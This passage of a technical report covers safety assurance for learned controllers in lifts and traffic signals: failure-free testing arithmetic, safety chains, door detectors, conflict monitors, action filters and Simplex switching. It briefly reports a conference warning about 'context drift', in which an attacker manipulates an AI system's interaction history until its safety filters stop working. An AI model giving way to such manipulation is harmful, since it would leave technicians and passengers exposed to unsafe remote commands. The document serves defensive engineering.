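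The "as good as a competent human" test judges a controller more by its individual decisions than by total injuries. At a junction, the human would be a trained officer directing traffic by hand. A competent officer would not wave cars into someone on the crossing, so a controller that does this fails the test even if injuries fall overall. The test works less well when harm comes from many decisions that each look reasonable, such as slightly longer waits that lead people to cross on red.

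A city would do best to require both a lower total and no increase for any group, and to put both conditions in writing before the trial starts. Pedestrians did not choose the new controller and get little of the time it saves, so a lower total is a poor reason to put them at more risk. The second condition is harder to check. In a town a tenth of the size, the same change would raise pedestrian injuries from 10 a year to 14, which could easily happen by chance. Small towns would need to pool their data or use earlier signs of danger, such as the number of people still on the crossing when the side road's light turns green.

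The choice among these principles is political, and the body that answers to the public should make it, not the supplier. The choice also depends on how safe people want machines to be compared with humans.

### How much failure-free running supports a claimed rate

Engineers turn the chosen target into a limit on dangerous failures per hour and then have to show that the system meets it. Finding failures in testing is not enough, because a failure shows that the program can fail, but not whether it fails too often (*How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, 2026).

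The simplest evidence is a long run without dangerous failures. If such failures happen at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in a given time is:

chance of no failure = e^(−rate × time)

A system that only just misses its limit could pass a short test by luck. To keep the chance of such a lucky pass at 5%, the engineer sets the expression equal to 0.05 and solves for the time:

time = ln(20) / rate ≈ 3 / rate

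Here, "95% confidence" means that a system worse than the limit would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this describes the test and does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough.

| Claimed limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free hours needed | On one unit | On 10,000 units |
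|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The middle row shows the least strict limit for SIL 3 in continuous use. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 30 million hours to about 47 million. For cars, where the usual measure is deaths per mile, the same formula gives a requirement of hundreds of millions of miles.

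A fleet makes the middle row look achievable, but the figure of 125 days depends on three assumptions.

The first is that the units are independent. Ten thousand copies of one network share all its faults. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) warn in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that identical channels tend to fail together under the same conditions. The hours still count separately if each unit meets its own mix of situations, but if all the units are in one city during the same week of fog, their hours largely repeat the same test.

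The software must also stay unchanged. A supplier that retrains every 30 days collects only 7.2 million hours on each version, enough to support a limit of about one failure in 2.4 million hours. Counting hours from earlier versions means assuming that retraining made nothing worse. A supplier that retrains and restarts the count after every failure also gets several chances to record a failure-free run by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of when to stop testing. It offers a rule that limits the chance of stopping before new kinds of failure have become rare enough.

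Finally, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), each kind of input must be as likely in the test as in real operation. For example, a 125-day test from May to September does not match year-round use, because it includes no ice.

Evidence from other conditions still has some value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which a car has driven safely in winter and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free scenarios in winter then replace only about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

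### Why testing alone runs out

In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing. For this observer, the chance that it survives a further period is:

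chance of surviving = past failure-free time / (past failure-free time + further time)

A controller that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. After 30 million failure-free hours, it has an even chance of another 30 million. Showing an even chance of a billion more would take a billion failure-free hours of observation.

Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, based on how long testing would take. They call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, the rate in the middle row of the table. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

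Reaching the target by fixing each fault as it appears can take far too long, because testing finds the frequent faults first and those that remain are ever rarer. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement of an experimental program that became steadily more reliable as testers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run can rule that out.

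Faster testing helps systems that receive inputs infrequently. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a program that receives one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to test each one, could reach their target in 16 months. Faster testing doesn't help a program that handles ten inputs a second, as a flight control system does, and a car's driving software is much closer to that case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the check that marks each result as a pass or fail is right. They also say they did not set a fixed numerical limit, because what testing can show depends on the system and the budget.

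According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, even though the standard also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### What prior evidence adds

By the time engineers test a controller, they have usually run simulations and checked the design, and may have fully verified a simple safety layer. Bayesian statistics lets them count this evidence. Before the test, they state how strongly they believe the system is good enough, then they update that belief with the results.

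When the data contain few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends mostly on the prior, which is the belief held before seeing the data. Even a prior that looks neutral can make the system seem safer. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice, puts more weight on failure rates near zero than a uniform prior does.

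Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for less. The assessor states only a confidence that the system meets a strict engineering goal, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose that the limit is 1 in 10 million hours and the engineering goal is a hundred times stricter. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just does so, and one that misses it is only just over the limit. Working their formula through for a clean test and a final confidence of 95% gives:

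| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 50% | 30 million |
| 20% | 44 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the testing needed to a quarter of what the simple formula gives. An assessor who starts at even odds needs about as many hours as the formula gives, and a sceptic needs more. For a limit of 1 in a billion hours, even an assessor who starts at 90% confidence needs 750 million hours, or more than eight years of testing on 10,000 units.

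The 90% confidence also needs evidence to support it. Littlewood and Strigini examine the claim that a developer's methods have always worked before. If all n earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. Few developers of learned controllers have eight earlier products that demonstrably met such a target, so a good track record alone rarely justifies that much confidence. The Bayesian reply is right that prior evidence counts, but it doesn't overturn the 1993 argument for the strictest targets.

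Engineers can reduce the testing more effectively by setting a less strict reliability target for the learned controller. Suppose the controller gives a dangerous command at most once in 10,000 hours, and an independent safety layer fails to block at most one in 1,000 of those commands. Together they let through at most one dangerous command in 10 million hours. To show each figure with 95% confidence, engineers need to run the controller for 30,000 hours without a dangerous command, which takes about 12 days on 100 units, and test the safety layer on 3,000 realistic dangerous commands, all of which it must block. They then have at least 90% confidence that both figures hold.

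This calculation is valid only if the layer is no more likely to fail when the controller fails than at other times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) states that if the failures of two components may be linked in any way at all, testing them separately has no advantage over testing the whole system. The evidence that the failures are not linked therefore has to come from the design.

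## Lifts: keeping protection separate from the learned controller

A lift is the easiest of the four systems to hand over to a learned controller, because a few simple devices can stop the lift car whatever the controller commands. These devices protect people well from dangerous movement of the car, but only partly from the doors. They do not affect where the controller sends people or how long a technician waits before testing a brake.

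### The safety chain

ISO 22201, *Lifts (elevators)* (2009), uses the term "safety chain" for the devices that together perform a lift's safety functions. Traditionally, their contacts are wired in series, so opening any one of them cuts the current to the motor and the brake. A cut wire or a power failure has the same effect. The brake needs current to hold it off against its spring, so the spring applies it when the current stops.

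Door contacts prevent the car from moving unless the doors are closed. Each landing door has a lock with a contact that closes only when the lock has engaged, and the car door has its own contact. Under the Lifts Directive, the car must not be able to start until all landing doors are shut and locked. If someone forces open the third-floor door while the car is passing the ninth floor, the car stops.

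The overspeed governor measures the car's speed, typically with a wheel turned by a rope attached to the car. If the car goes somewhat too fast, a switch on the governor opens the safety chain. If it keeps accelerating, the governor grips its own rope, which pulls the wedges of the safety gear against the guide rails and stops the car. In this traditional design, the last step needs no electricity. The European Union requires that a lift be unable to start while its safety gear is out of action.

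Opening a contact doesn't help if the brake is too weak to hold the car, which could then drift away from a landing while someone is stepping out. Modern lifts therefore have another device that detects this movement and stops the car with a second or specially monitored brake. The design must still allow a car to move with its doors open within a short zone at the landing, to line up its floor with the building's. ISO limits the speed of this movement to 0.8 metres per second on arrival and 0.3 for later corrections.

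### Integrity levels for programmable electronics

In some lifts, programmable electronics replace part of this wiring. ISO 22201 lists 51 functions that such electronics may perform and gives each one a safety integrity level. The table shows some of them.

| What the device detects | SIL in the 2009 edition |
|---|---|
| A landing door is unlocked, or a car or landing door is open | 3 |
| Someone has pressed an emergency stop switch | 3 |
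| A technician has switched the lift to inspection from the car roof | 3 |
| The car is going too fast | 2 |
| The car is moving uncontrolled | 2 |
| The car is outside the landing zone while levelling with open doors | 2 |
| The safety gear has gripped | 1 |
| The car has passed its final limit | 1 |

A SIL 3 function in continuous use must not fail dangerously more than about once in 1,100 years on one lift. Detecting that the safety gear has gripped needs only SIL 1, probably because the gear is already holding the car by then. Most of the 51 functions must respond by cutting power to the motor and brake. After uncontrolled movement, the lift must also stay out of service until someone resets it by hand.

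A manufacturer can add a function that isn't on the list, but must first assess the risk. The worst single hazard may occur at most 5 times in 10 million years per lift, or once in 200 years across 10,000 lifts. No lift function may be SIL 4, so if the analysis calls for that level, ISO tells designers to make the lift inherently safer, add protection or divide the function among independent devices.

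ISO 22201 builds on IEC 61508, whose current edition contains no accepted way to certify a neural network for these jobs, so learned software has to stay outside the chain for now. ISO has withdrawn the 2009 edition and replaced it with ISO 22201-1:2017, and the 2026 lift standard revises the levels again. The figures above therefore indicate the relative importance of the functions but are not suitable as design values.

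### What AI does in lifts

In the mid-1990s Robert Crites and Andrew Barto, at the University of Massachusetts, used reinforcement learning to dispatch four simulated lifts in a ten-storey building. The penalty depended on the square of each waiting time, so one long wait counted for more than several short ones. After training on about 60,000 hours of simulated traffic, or nearly seven years, the dispatcher beat the conventional rules they compared it with.

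Commercial dispatchers can use learning more cautiously. Mitsubishi Electric's ΣAI-2200C, for example, uses a neural network to forecast passenger traffic and then chooses among dispatching rules that engineers wrote. Manufacturers also sell fault-prediction services, such as TK Elevator's MAX and KONE's 24/7 Connected Services. Elevator World describes how a connected lift could report that a part is about to break, book a technician and receive new settings based on machine learning. A trained network can also check camera images for people in the doorway.

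| Use of AI | Does it touch a safety function? | What protects people if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which car answers a call | Not in ordinary service, but it can if it stays active in a fire | The safety chain, and a separate fire mode |
| Door camera added to the existing detector | Yes, but it only adds to the protection | The existing detector and the limits on the door's force and energy |
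| Door camera replacing the existing detector | Yes | Only the limits on force and energy |
| Predicting faults | Indirectly, if it delays tests of safety devices | Fixed test dates |
| Remote resets and updates | Yes, if they can restart a tripped lift or change safety software | A reset at the lift, and memory that nobody can rewrite remotely |

### The door detector in numbers

Doors deserve the most attention. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Lifts Directive 2014/33/EU* (2026) lists door malfunctions and lift cars stopping out of line with the floor among the most common causes of accidents to users in 2021 and 2022.

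Take a lift whose doorway is obstructed 20 times a day while the doors are closing, and a trained detector that misses 1 obstruction in 10,000. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector:

misses per lift per year = 20 × 365 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.7

Across 10,000 lifts, that is about 7,300 misses a year. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would count as SIL 3 or better for a function needed less than once a year. But this function is needed 20 times a day, so it is judged by its failures per hour. The detector fails about 8 times per 100,000 hours, which is about eight times the maximum rate allowed even for SIL 1.

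To reach SIL 3 without other protection, the detector could miss at most about 1 obstruction in 8 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing it on about 25 million realistic obstructions with no misses. Improving the network is therefore an unpromising way to make the door safe.

Lift standards have never relied on a detector alone to protect passengers from closing doors. *Lift door passenger protection devices* (2018), from the British lift industry association LEIA, explains that the standards have long limited the force and impact of closing doors and required a simple reopening device, such as a single light beam. Since 2003 the accessibility standard has recognised that a full-height detector should supplement that device.

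The closing force may not exceed 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram object. According to Avire, a maker of door detectors, EN 81-20, the European lift standard, also limits the kinetic energy of the moving door parts to 10 joules. Since

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

door parts with a mass of 100 kilograms may close at an average of about 0.45 metres per second, and heavier ones must go more slowly.

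The safety claim has to rest on these limits. It should be that a closing door does not seriously injure anyone, even if the detector misses them. If the force limiter is out of adjustment on one lift in 1,000, only about 7 of the 7,300 misses a year happen at a door that can press too hard. A technician can check the limiter on site in minutes with a force gauge, but cannot check the network's miss rate there.

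The claim has exceptions. A push that wouldn't bruise most people can knock over someone frail. The doors may also close fully on a thin object such as a dog's lead, in which case the door contacts close and the car leaves with the lead trapped. The required detector may not help. Avire's *Elevator Light Curtains* explains that the detector only has to detect objects at least 50 millimetres across, and that it may switch off for the last 20 millimetres of closing. A trained camera might recognise the lead, which is a good reason to add one.

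The average miss rate also does not show who is most likely to be hit. A trained detector's errors are systematic, so it might miss the same resident's dark walking stick every evening when the sun is low. Tests should cover sticks, wheelchairs, small children and trailing straps separately, in real lobby lighting. They should also measure delay, because Elevator World notes that a safety function that reacts too slowly fails every time, however reliable its parts are. If a door moving at 0.3 metres per second is 5 centimetres from someone's hand, the camera and motor have about 0.17 seconds to stop it.

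The safest arrangement keeps the existing light-beam detector and lets the camera only hold or reopen the door. Passengers are then no less safe than before when the camera misses something, though its false alarms will keep people waiting. If a manufacturer removes the light beams to save money, or lets the camera close the door early when the doorway looks empty, the camera's misses can make passengers less safe.

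### Harm with every contact closed

A lift can hurt people even when its safety chain works. In a fire, a dispatcher that answers calls as usual could open the doors on the burning floor. For lifts that people may use in a fire, the Lifts Directive requires controls that can prevent stops at certain floors and give rescue teams priority. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to have the fire signal switch control from the learned dispatcher to a conventional program. A test engineer can then turn on the fire signal, make the dispatcher send wrong commands and confirm that the lift does not respond to them.

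Someone in a wheelchair needs space in the car and enough time to get in. A dispatcher that minimises average waiting time may keep sending this person nearly full cars, and if it treats each new button press as a new call, it will record several short waits instead of one long one. Squaring the waiting times, as Crites and Barto did, helps only if the system measures the whole wait. Building owners should ask for these passengers' waiting times separately. The law gives such passengers little to rely on. The European Commission found that people often read the Directive's accessibility requirement as optional and that it contains nothing on how long a lift may be out of service.

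Fault prediction can weaken the safety chain without sending it any command. Some failures stay hidden until the next test, and the average chance that such a device has already failed is roughly:

chance of hidden failure = failure rate × time between tests / 2

If a device fails once in 1,000 years and is tested every six months, it has a 0.00025 chance of failing when needed, which is within SIL 3 for rare demand. If the maintenance company relies on a reassuring prediction and tests every three years instead, the chance rises to 0.0015 and the device drops to SIL 2.

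Supporters of prediction can fairly argue that skilled technicians are scarce and that sending them where parts are wearing out may prevent more accidents than a fixed schedule. This argument is stronger for doors, which produce data on every trip, than for safety gear, which may not operate for years and so gives a model almost no data to learn from. Predictions should be allowed to bring a visit forward, but not to postpone the test of a safety device. EU law leaves this matter to the member states. Independent maintenance firms may also be unable to check a manufacturer's predictions. Their association told the European Commission that proprietary systems and tools already hinder their work.

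Remote commands can also bypass the separation. When a lift has stopped because of uncontrolled movement, the manual reset gives a technician the chance to inspect the brake. An AI that clears such stops remotely removes that check. Remote updates are even more dangerous if they can reach the safety electronics. Elevator World points out that electronics with write-once memory allow little more than remote monitoring. This limit is good for safety, though it is a drawback for a company that wants to cut maintenance visits.

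A lift's safe state is to stop, which can trap people between floors. If a new controller causes one extra entrapment per lift per year, a fleet of 10,000 lifts will have about 27 more a day. Evaluations of a learned controller should therefore count unnecessary stops as well as missed dangers. The Directive requires a means of rescue and a two-way link to a rescue service, and both the link and the emergency lighting must work without mains power.

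### New standards and the Machinery Regulation

ISO's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026), or ISO 8100-1, is the new main standard for passenger lifts. It revises the rules for safety electronics, adds requirements for cybersecurity and automatic rescue, and covers electrical ways of triggering the safety gear, traditionally triggered by a mechanical governor. Its companion, ISO 8100-2, covers component testing. ISO 8100-1 adds no special requirements for accessible lifts, firefighting lifts or behaviour after a fire alarm, which other standards cover. A developer who tests a dispatcher only against ISO 8100-1 will therefore miss two of the hazards above.

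The European version replaces EN 81-20. According to BSI's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026), countries must adopt it by December 2026 and withdraw conflicting national standards by June 2029. Lift makers that follow it get a legal presumption of conformity only once the EU lists it as a harmonised standard. Elevator World's *The Latest News on the (EN-)ISO 8100 Development* (2025) forecast the listing for the third quarter of 2026, but Özcan's *Una nuova era per gli ascensori* (2026) describes it as still only a possibility at the end of July.

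The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Ordinary passenger lifts stay under the Lifts Directive, but many of the Regulation's safety requirements will reach them through a cross-reference. The Directive applies the essential requirements of machinery law to any relevant risk that it doesn't cover itself. It refers to the old Machinery Directive, and from January that reference will count as a reference to the Regulation. Özcan draws out the main consequences for lifts:

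- Connecting a lift to a remote system must not create a hazard, and manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data from corruption.
- A log of safety-software versions and interventions must cover five years.
- A loss of power or communication must not start the lift unexpectedly or block a stop command.
- A system that learns or acts autonomously must stay within its defined task and allow people to correct it, and data on its safety-related decisions must be kept for a year.
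- A notified body must assess safety functions that evolve through machine learning.

Certificates issued before January remain valid but do not cover the new requirements, so manufacturers may need an additional assessment for these. It is unclear how much they must do, because the European Commission says the term "relevant risk" leaves considerable room for interpretation. The term "self-evolving behaviour" is also open to interpretation. It clearly covers a door detector that keeps learning in the building, but a manufacturer could argue that it does not cover a network trained at the factory and then frozen. If that argument were accepted, the frozen network would not get an outside check, even though it can still miss people.

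### The debate over lifts and AI

The Commission concluded in its evaluation that European lifts are safe and that serious and fatal accidents have fallen since the rules began in 1995. It admitted that it could not verify this objectively, because no official accident statistics exist. The figures came from the European Lift Association, which represents manufacturers, and they also showed a rise in minor accidents to users. Without knowing how often existing door detectors let people get hurt, nobody can show that a learned detector is at least as safe.

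The list of lift safety components that need their own certificate has not changed since 1995. It includes locks for landing doors but not door detectors, which an assessor examines only as part of the whole lift. Some of those consulted wanted to add safety-related software to the list, while others thought the existing requirements were enough. The European Commission plans to study the list further, along with accessibility, access to lifts' operating systems for repair, and energy use.

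At the manufacturers' association's conference on AI in Rotterdam on 28 May 2026, security testers from the consultancy Sopra Steria warned about cyberattacks on lifts. *Asamblea General y Conferencia de la ELA 2026* (Göbel, 2026) reports that they showed how attackers can study second-hand control boards, get in through a mobile app and use a weakness in a cloud service to reach thousands of lifts within seconds. A hard-wired safety chain would still stop a car from travelling with its doors open, but attackers could strand passengers in many buildings at once, and rescue services could not reach them all quickly.

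Tijmen Molema of Liftinstituut, a Dutch certification body, warned of "context drift", in which an attacker manipulates an AI system's interaction history until its safety filters stop working. This is a serious risk for an AI assistant that advises technicians or issues remote commands, but it does not apply to a frozen door detector that judges each image separately. A frozen network is normally deterministic and can still miss people, although another speaker, Frank Roussel, said the real challenge is to make "non-deterministic" AI meet the rules for safety software.

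## Traffic signals: limiting what the learned controller can command

A junction has to keep sending crossing streams of traffic through the same space, whereas a lift can stop and wait for a technician when something goes wrong. The junction's protection must therefore work every time the lights change. A learned controller can operate safely there only if the signal cabinet restricts which of its commands take effect.

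### The layers in a signal cabinet

The timing plan sets how long each movement normally gets green. According to *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from MARC, the Kansas City area's regional council, a controller typically follows a schedule of plans for different traffic conditions, and in some areas operators can switch plans after an accident. The controller's own rules, such as the length of the yellow and the shortest permitted green, form the layer beneath the plan, and the separate conflict monitor is the last layer.

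A learned controller should replace only the timing plan. It sends requests, such as "end this green" or "serve the side road next", to the conventional controller, which carries them out under its own rules. The learned controller has no command to light a lamp or skip a yellow.

The monitor needs a list of movements that must never have green together. This is a list for a four-way junction in a country that drives on the right:

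| | Main road, both directions | Main road left-turn arrow | Side road | Walk across main road | Walk across side road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, both directions | – | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict | Allowed |
| Main road left-turn arrow | Conflict | – | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| Side road | Conflict | Conflict | – | Allowed | Conflict |
| Walk across main road | Conflict | Conflict | Allowed | – | Allowed |
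| Walk across side road | Allowed | Conflict | Conflict | Allowed | – |

Many junctions also let drivers turn left on an ordinary green, through gaps in the oncoming traffic. Both directions of the main road are supposed to have green at the same time, so the monitor allows it and can't prevent a collision between a turning car and an oncoming one.

A fault might light the side road's green while the main road's is still on. The monitor measures voltage on both green circuits. If both stay on for long enough, typically about half a second, a relay disconnects the lamps from the controller and connects them to a flasher. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red on all approaches after a malfunction, while Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring* specifies flashing yellow. Red is safer because flashing yellow in the United States means "proceed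 with caution" and doesn't require anyone to stop.

The junction then keeps flashing until a technician repairs it, as Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* explains. Under the City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Flash Reset Procedure* (2017), the technician traces and repairs the fault and records it in the controller's logbook before resetting the monitor by hand. The logbook becomes more useful once a city installs a learned controller. If the network can only send requests, it should never trip the monitor, so a rise in trips after installation suggests that the separation has failed.

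Engineers can test the monitor without the controller. Washington State's transport department, WSDOT (2024), connects it to a device that simulates conflicting greens and supply failures. For this test the technician replaces the junction's programming card, which holds the conflict list, with a laboratory card, so the test checks the electronics but not whether the list suits the junction. A field test has to check the list while a police officer directs traffic. City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) describes such a test and includes a conflict sheet. Neither test covers another problem that Jefferson County mentions, in which strong wind turns a signal head towards the wrong road and drivers see the wrong light although the voltages are correct.

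### Fixed time limits

The conflict monitor prevents simultaneous greens, but a green that follows the previous one too quickly is also dangerous. The length of the yellow comes from the distance a driver needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with one second to react and braking at 3 m/s², this is about 46 metres. A driver closer than that when the yellow appears has to continue, and needs enough time to reach the stop line. Dividing the distance by the speed gives:

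yellow = reaction time + speed / (2 × braking) = 1 + 13.9 / 6 ≈ 3.3 seconds

A car that crosses the line at the last moment of yellow still has to get through the junction. If the junction is 20 metres long and the car 5 metres:

all-red = (junction length + vehicle length) / speed = 25 / 13.9 ≈ 1.8 seconds

Each change therefore takes about 5.1 seconds, during which almost nobody starts moving. A network rewarded for reducing delay would earn more reward by shortening this time, so the cabinet must keep it fixed. Engineers also have to check the assumptions behind these timings at each site. On a wet road where drivers brake at 2 m/s², the yellow should last 4.5 seconds. An 18-metre lorry needs 2.7 seconds to clear the junction, and a cyclist riding at 20 km/h needs about 4 seconds.

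A minimum green, here 7 seconds, stops the controller from ending the green just as the first driver moves off. Pedestrians need longer. If the main road is 12 metres wide and people walk at 1.2 metres per second, crossing takes 10 seconds. With a 7-second walk signal before that, the side road's green must last at least 17 seconds whenever someone is crossing the main road. A person who walks at 0.8 metres per second and starts at the end of the walk signal needs another 5 seconds, which the designer can add permanently or have a sensor add when needed.

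The maximum wait is harder to enforce. Suppose the main road may keep green for 60 seconds and its left-turn arrow for 15, and each change between greens takes 5.1 seconds. If the movements follow a fixed order, the side road gets green again after at most 60 + 15 + 3 × 5.1 seconds, or about 90. However, many learned controllers can choose any movement next. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) cites a survey in which 62% of studies let the agent choose both the next movement and its duration. Such a controller could keep the side road waiting for an hour by alternating between the main road and the arrow, without exceeding either maximum green.

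The cabinet therefore needs a separate timer for each movement, to put that movement next in line for green before its 90 seconds run out. The timer should start when the movement's last green ends, even though this means an empty side road sometimes gets a green at night. If it started when a detector registered someone, a cyclist whom the detector missed would never get a green.

The limits must also be compatible with each other. If people are waiting everywhere, the shortest possible gap between the main road's greens is about 39 seconds (7 for the arrow, 17 for the side road and 15.3 for the changes), so a maximum wait of 30 seconds would sometimes leave the controller with no permitted command. With compatible maximum greens and waits in the cabinet, conventional equipment reliably catches five of the eight dangerous side-road commands in the earlier hazard table, instead of three.

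Learning can still be beneficial within these limits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes a controller that works within the eight-phase structure of real American signal controllers, which fixes which phases may run together. In simulation, it reduced average delay by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with well-tuned conventional signals that respond to detectors.

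### Filtering forbidden commands

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's commands as it runs and replacing any that would be unsafe. The simplest form is an action filter. Every second, the filter lists the commands that the limits permit, and the network chooses among them. Four seconds into the side road's green, the only permitted command is to hold it. Once the main road has been green for 60 seconds, the filter no longer permits holding it. If a sensor detects someone still on the crossing, the filter removes the command that would release traffic towards them.

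Developers can instead subtract points during training whenever the network breaks a limit. This makes violations less common but doesn't rule them out in situations that the training didn't cover. A filter prevents all violations of the rules it contains, if its inputs are correct. It should run in the conventional controller so that it keeps working if the computer running the network crashes.

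### Switching to a simple controller

A filter that checks one command at a time can permit a series of acceptable commands that leads to a situation with no safe way out. The Simplex design addresses this by pairing a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor predicts where the complex controller's commands are leading and hands control to the simple one while it can still keep the system safe. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace the idea to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors, and set out the conditions behind the guarantee:

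- The monitor never approves an unsafe command.
- The system starts in a state where the simple controller has a safe command, and each such command leads to another state of that kind.
- The assumptions behind the first two conditions hold at that moment.

At a junction, the simple controller can be a fixed timing plan that needs no detectors. In an invented example, a motorway exit has room for 40 cars before the queue reaches the motorway. When the monitor switches to the simple controller, the exit gets a green light as soon as the limits allow. At worst, pedestrians have just started to cross, so the exit waits 17 seconds plus 5.1 seconds for the signals to change. If a car arrives every 3 seconds, about 7.4 more join the queue before the light turns green.

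The queue then keeps growing for a while, because cars join the back before the movement at the front reaches them. If the movement travels back through the queue at one car per second:

longest queue = (cars waiting at the switch + 7.4) / (1 − 1/3)

To keep the queue below 40 cars, the monitor must switch when 19 are waiting, with less than half the space in use. But on an ordinary day a car may arrive only every 6 seconds, and switching at 29 cars would be early enough. On such a day, the monitor removes the learned controller for no benefit whenever the queue is between 19 and 29 cars. This is likely to happen at busy times, when better timing would help most.

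Bansal and colleagues propose to reduce this drawback by letting the safety layer and the network exchange information. Before overriding a command, the safety layer can send the network the limit that the command would break and request another command. The safety layer can also use some of the network's outputs, although safety standards normally forbid this.

In one experiment with a simulated car, the network failed to detect an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The older safety layer treated the obstacle as a threat, and the car finished its route in only 1 of 10 runs. The newer layer used the network's lane markings to place the obstacle in the other lane, and the car finished in 7 of 10. No car hit the obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time without a safety layer, while both safety layers stopped the car. In a separate simulator, requesting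 a new command from the network let the car complete 29 of 39 runs.

The improvement depends on strong assumptions, namely that the obstacles stood still, no sensor failed and the lane markings were correct. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use lane detection because it does not depend on obstacle detection, but both kinds of detection use the same camera and laser sensor, so low sun or dirt could affect both at once. If both fail, their analysis implies that the risk is at least as high as with the older safety layer, though no higher than with no safety layer.

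The conditions do not allow an engineer to use a learned forecast of arriving cars to move the switch from 19 cars to 29 if the forecast also feeds the learned controller. One bad forecast could then mislead the controller and also delay the protection against its mistake. Requesting another command from the network suits signals better, because the choices are few, the limits are explicit, and the cabinet can hold the current green for a second while it waits for the new command, unless a maximum has expired.

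### Experiments with simulated collisions

*SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023), an early study of action filters, used rules from American timing guidance on left turns. One rule treats a left turn without an arrow as unsafe if more than 15% of oncoming drivers exceed 45 mph. When the network chose such a turn, the filter set the left-turn signal to red.

The tests used an invented junction and a model of a real one in Cologne. Without the filter, the learned controller caused more collisions than a fixed timing plan. The filter reduced them by 94% at the invented junction and 86% in Cologne. With a different learning algorithm, the filtered controller averaged 0.2 collisions per run and 17 seconds of delay, compared with 7 collisions and 27 seconds for the fixed plan.

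Du and colleagues had argued that the filter could guarantee safety, but some collisions remained, all involving the yellow light. In one, a car entered the junction on yellow and was still there when the light turned red and conflicting traffic entered. The filter had no rule about clearing the junction, which is what the all-red time is for. The result supports filters but shows that they enforce only the rules they are given.

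Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CFLight*, changed the training instead. After each simulated collision, their program returns to the moment before it, and a second network predicts what would have happened with a different signal. The controller learns from the predicted outcomes as well as the real ones. At the Cologne junction, they obtained these results:

| Controller | Collisions per run | Average delay |
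|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained only to reduce waiting | 40 | 5.5 seconds |
| Fixed timing plan | 35 | 67 seconds |
| SafeLight's action filter | 13 | 23 seconds |
| CFLight | 5 | 20 seconds |
| Learned, trained only to avoid collisions | 4 | 711 seconds |

The controller in the last row avoided most collisions, but it kept vehicles waiting almost 12 minutes on average and served about a quarter fewer than the others, so a city should never judge a signal by collisions alone. Li and colleagues emphasise a 93% reduction, which another version of CFLight achieved at the invented junction, but the average delay there rose from 4 to 30 seconds and the number of vehicles served fell from 1,786 to 1,107. CFLight also doesn't block dangerous commands after training, so it would have to work within fixed limits.

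None of these figures predicts how many people would be hurt at a real junction. Du and colleagues produced collisions by making simulated drivers more likely to ignore other vehicles in the junction, and Li and colleagues set a "collision rate" of 40%. As a result, the first controller in the table had about one collision for every 50 vehicles. CFLight had 35 fewer collisions and added roughly 8 vehicle-hours of delay in total. On a real street, the delay could be similar but the number of collisions avoided would be thousands of times smaller, so a city can't use this comparison to decide whether the delay is worthwhile.

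Simulated collisions are more useful for comparing controllers under identical conditions and for finding out how crashes happen, as with the yellow light. But both studies assumed perfect vehicle detection, counted only collisions between vehicles, and did not model drivers becoming impatient after a long red.

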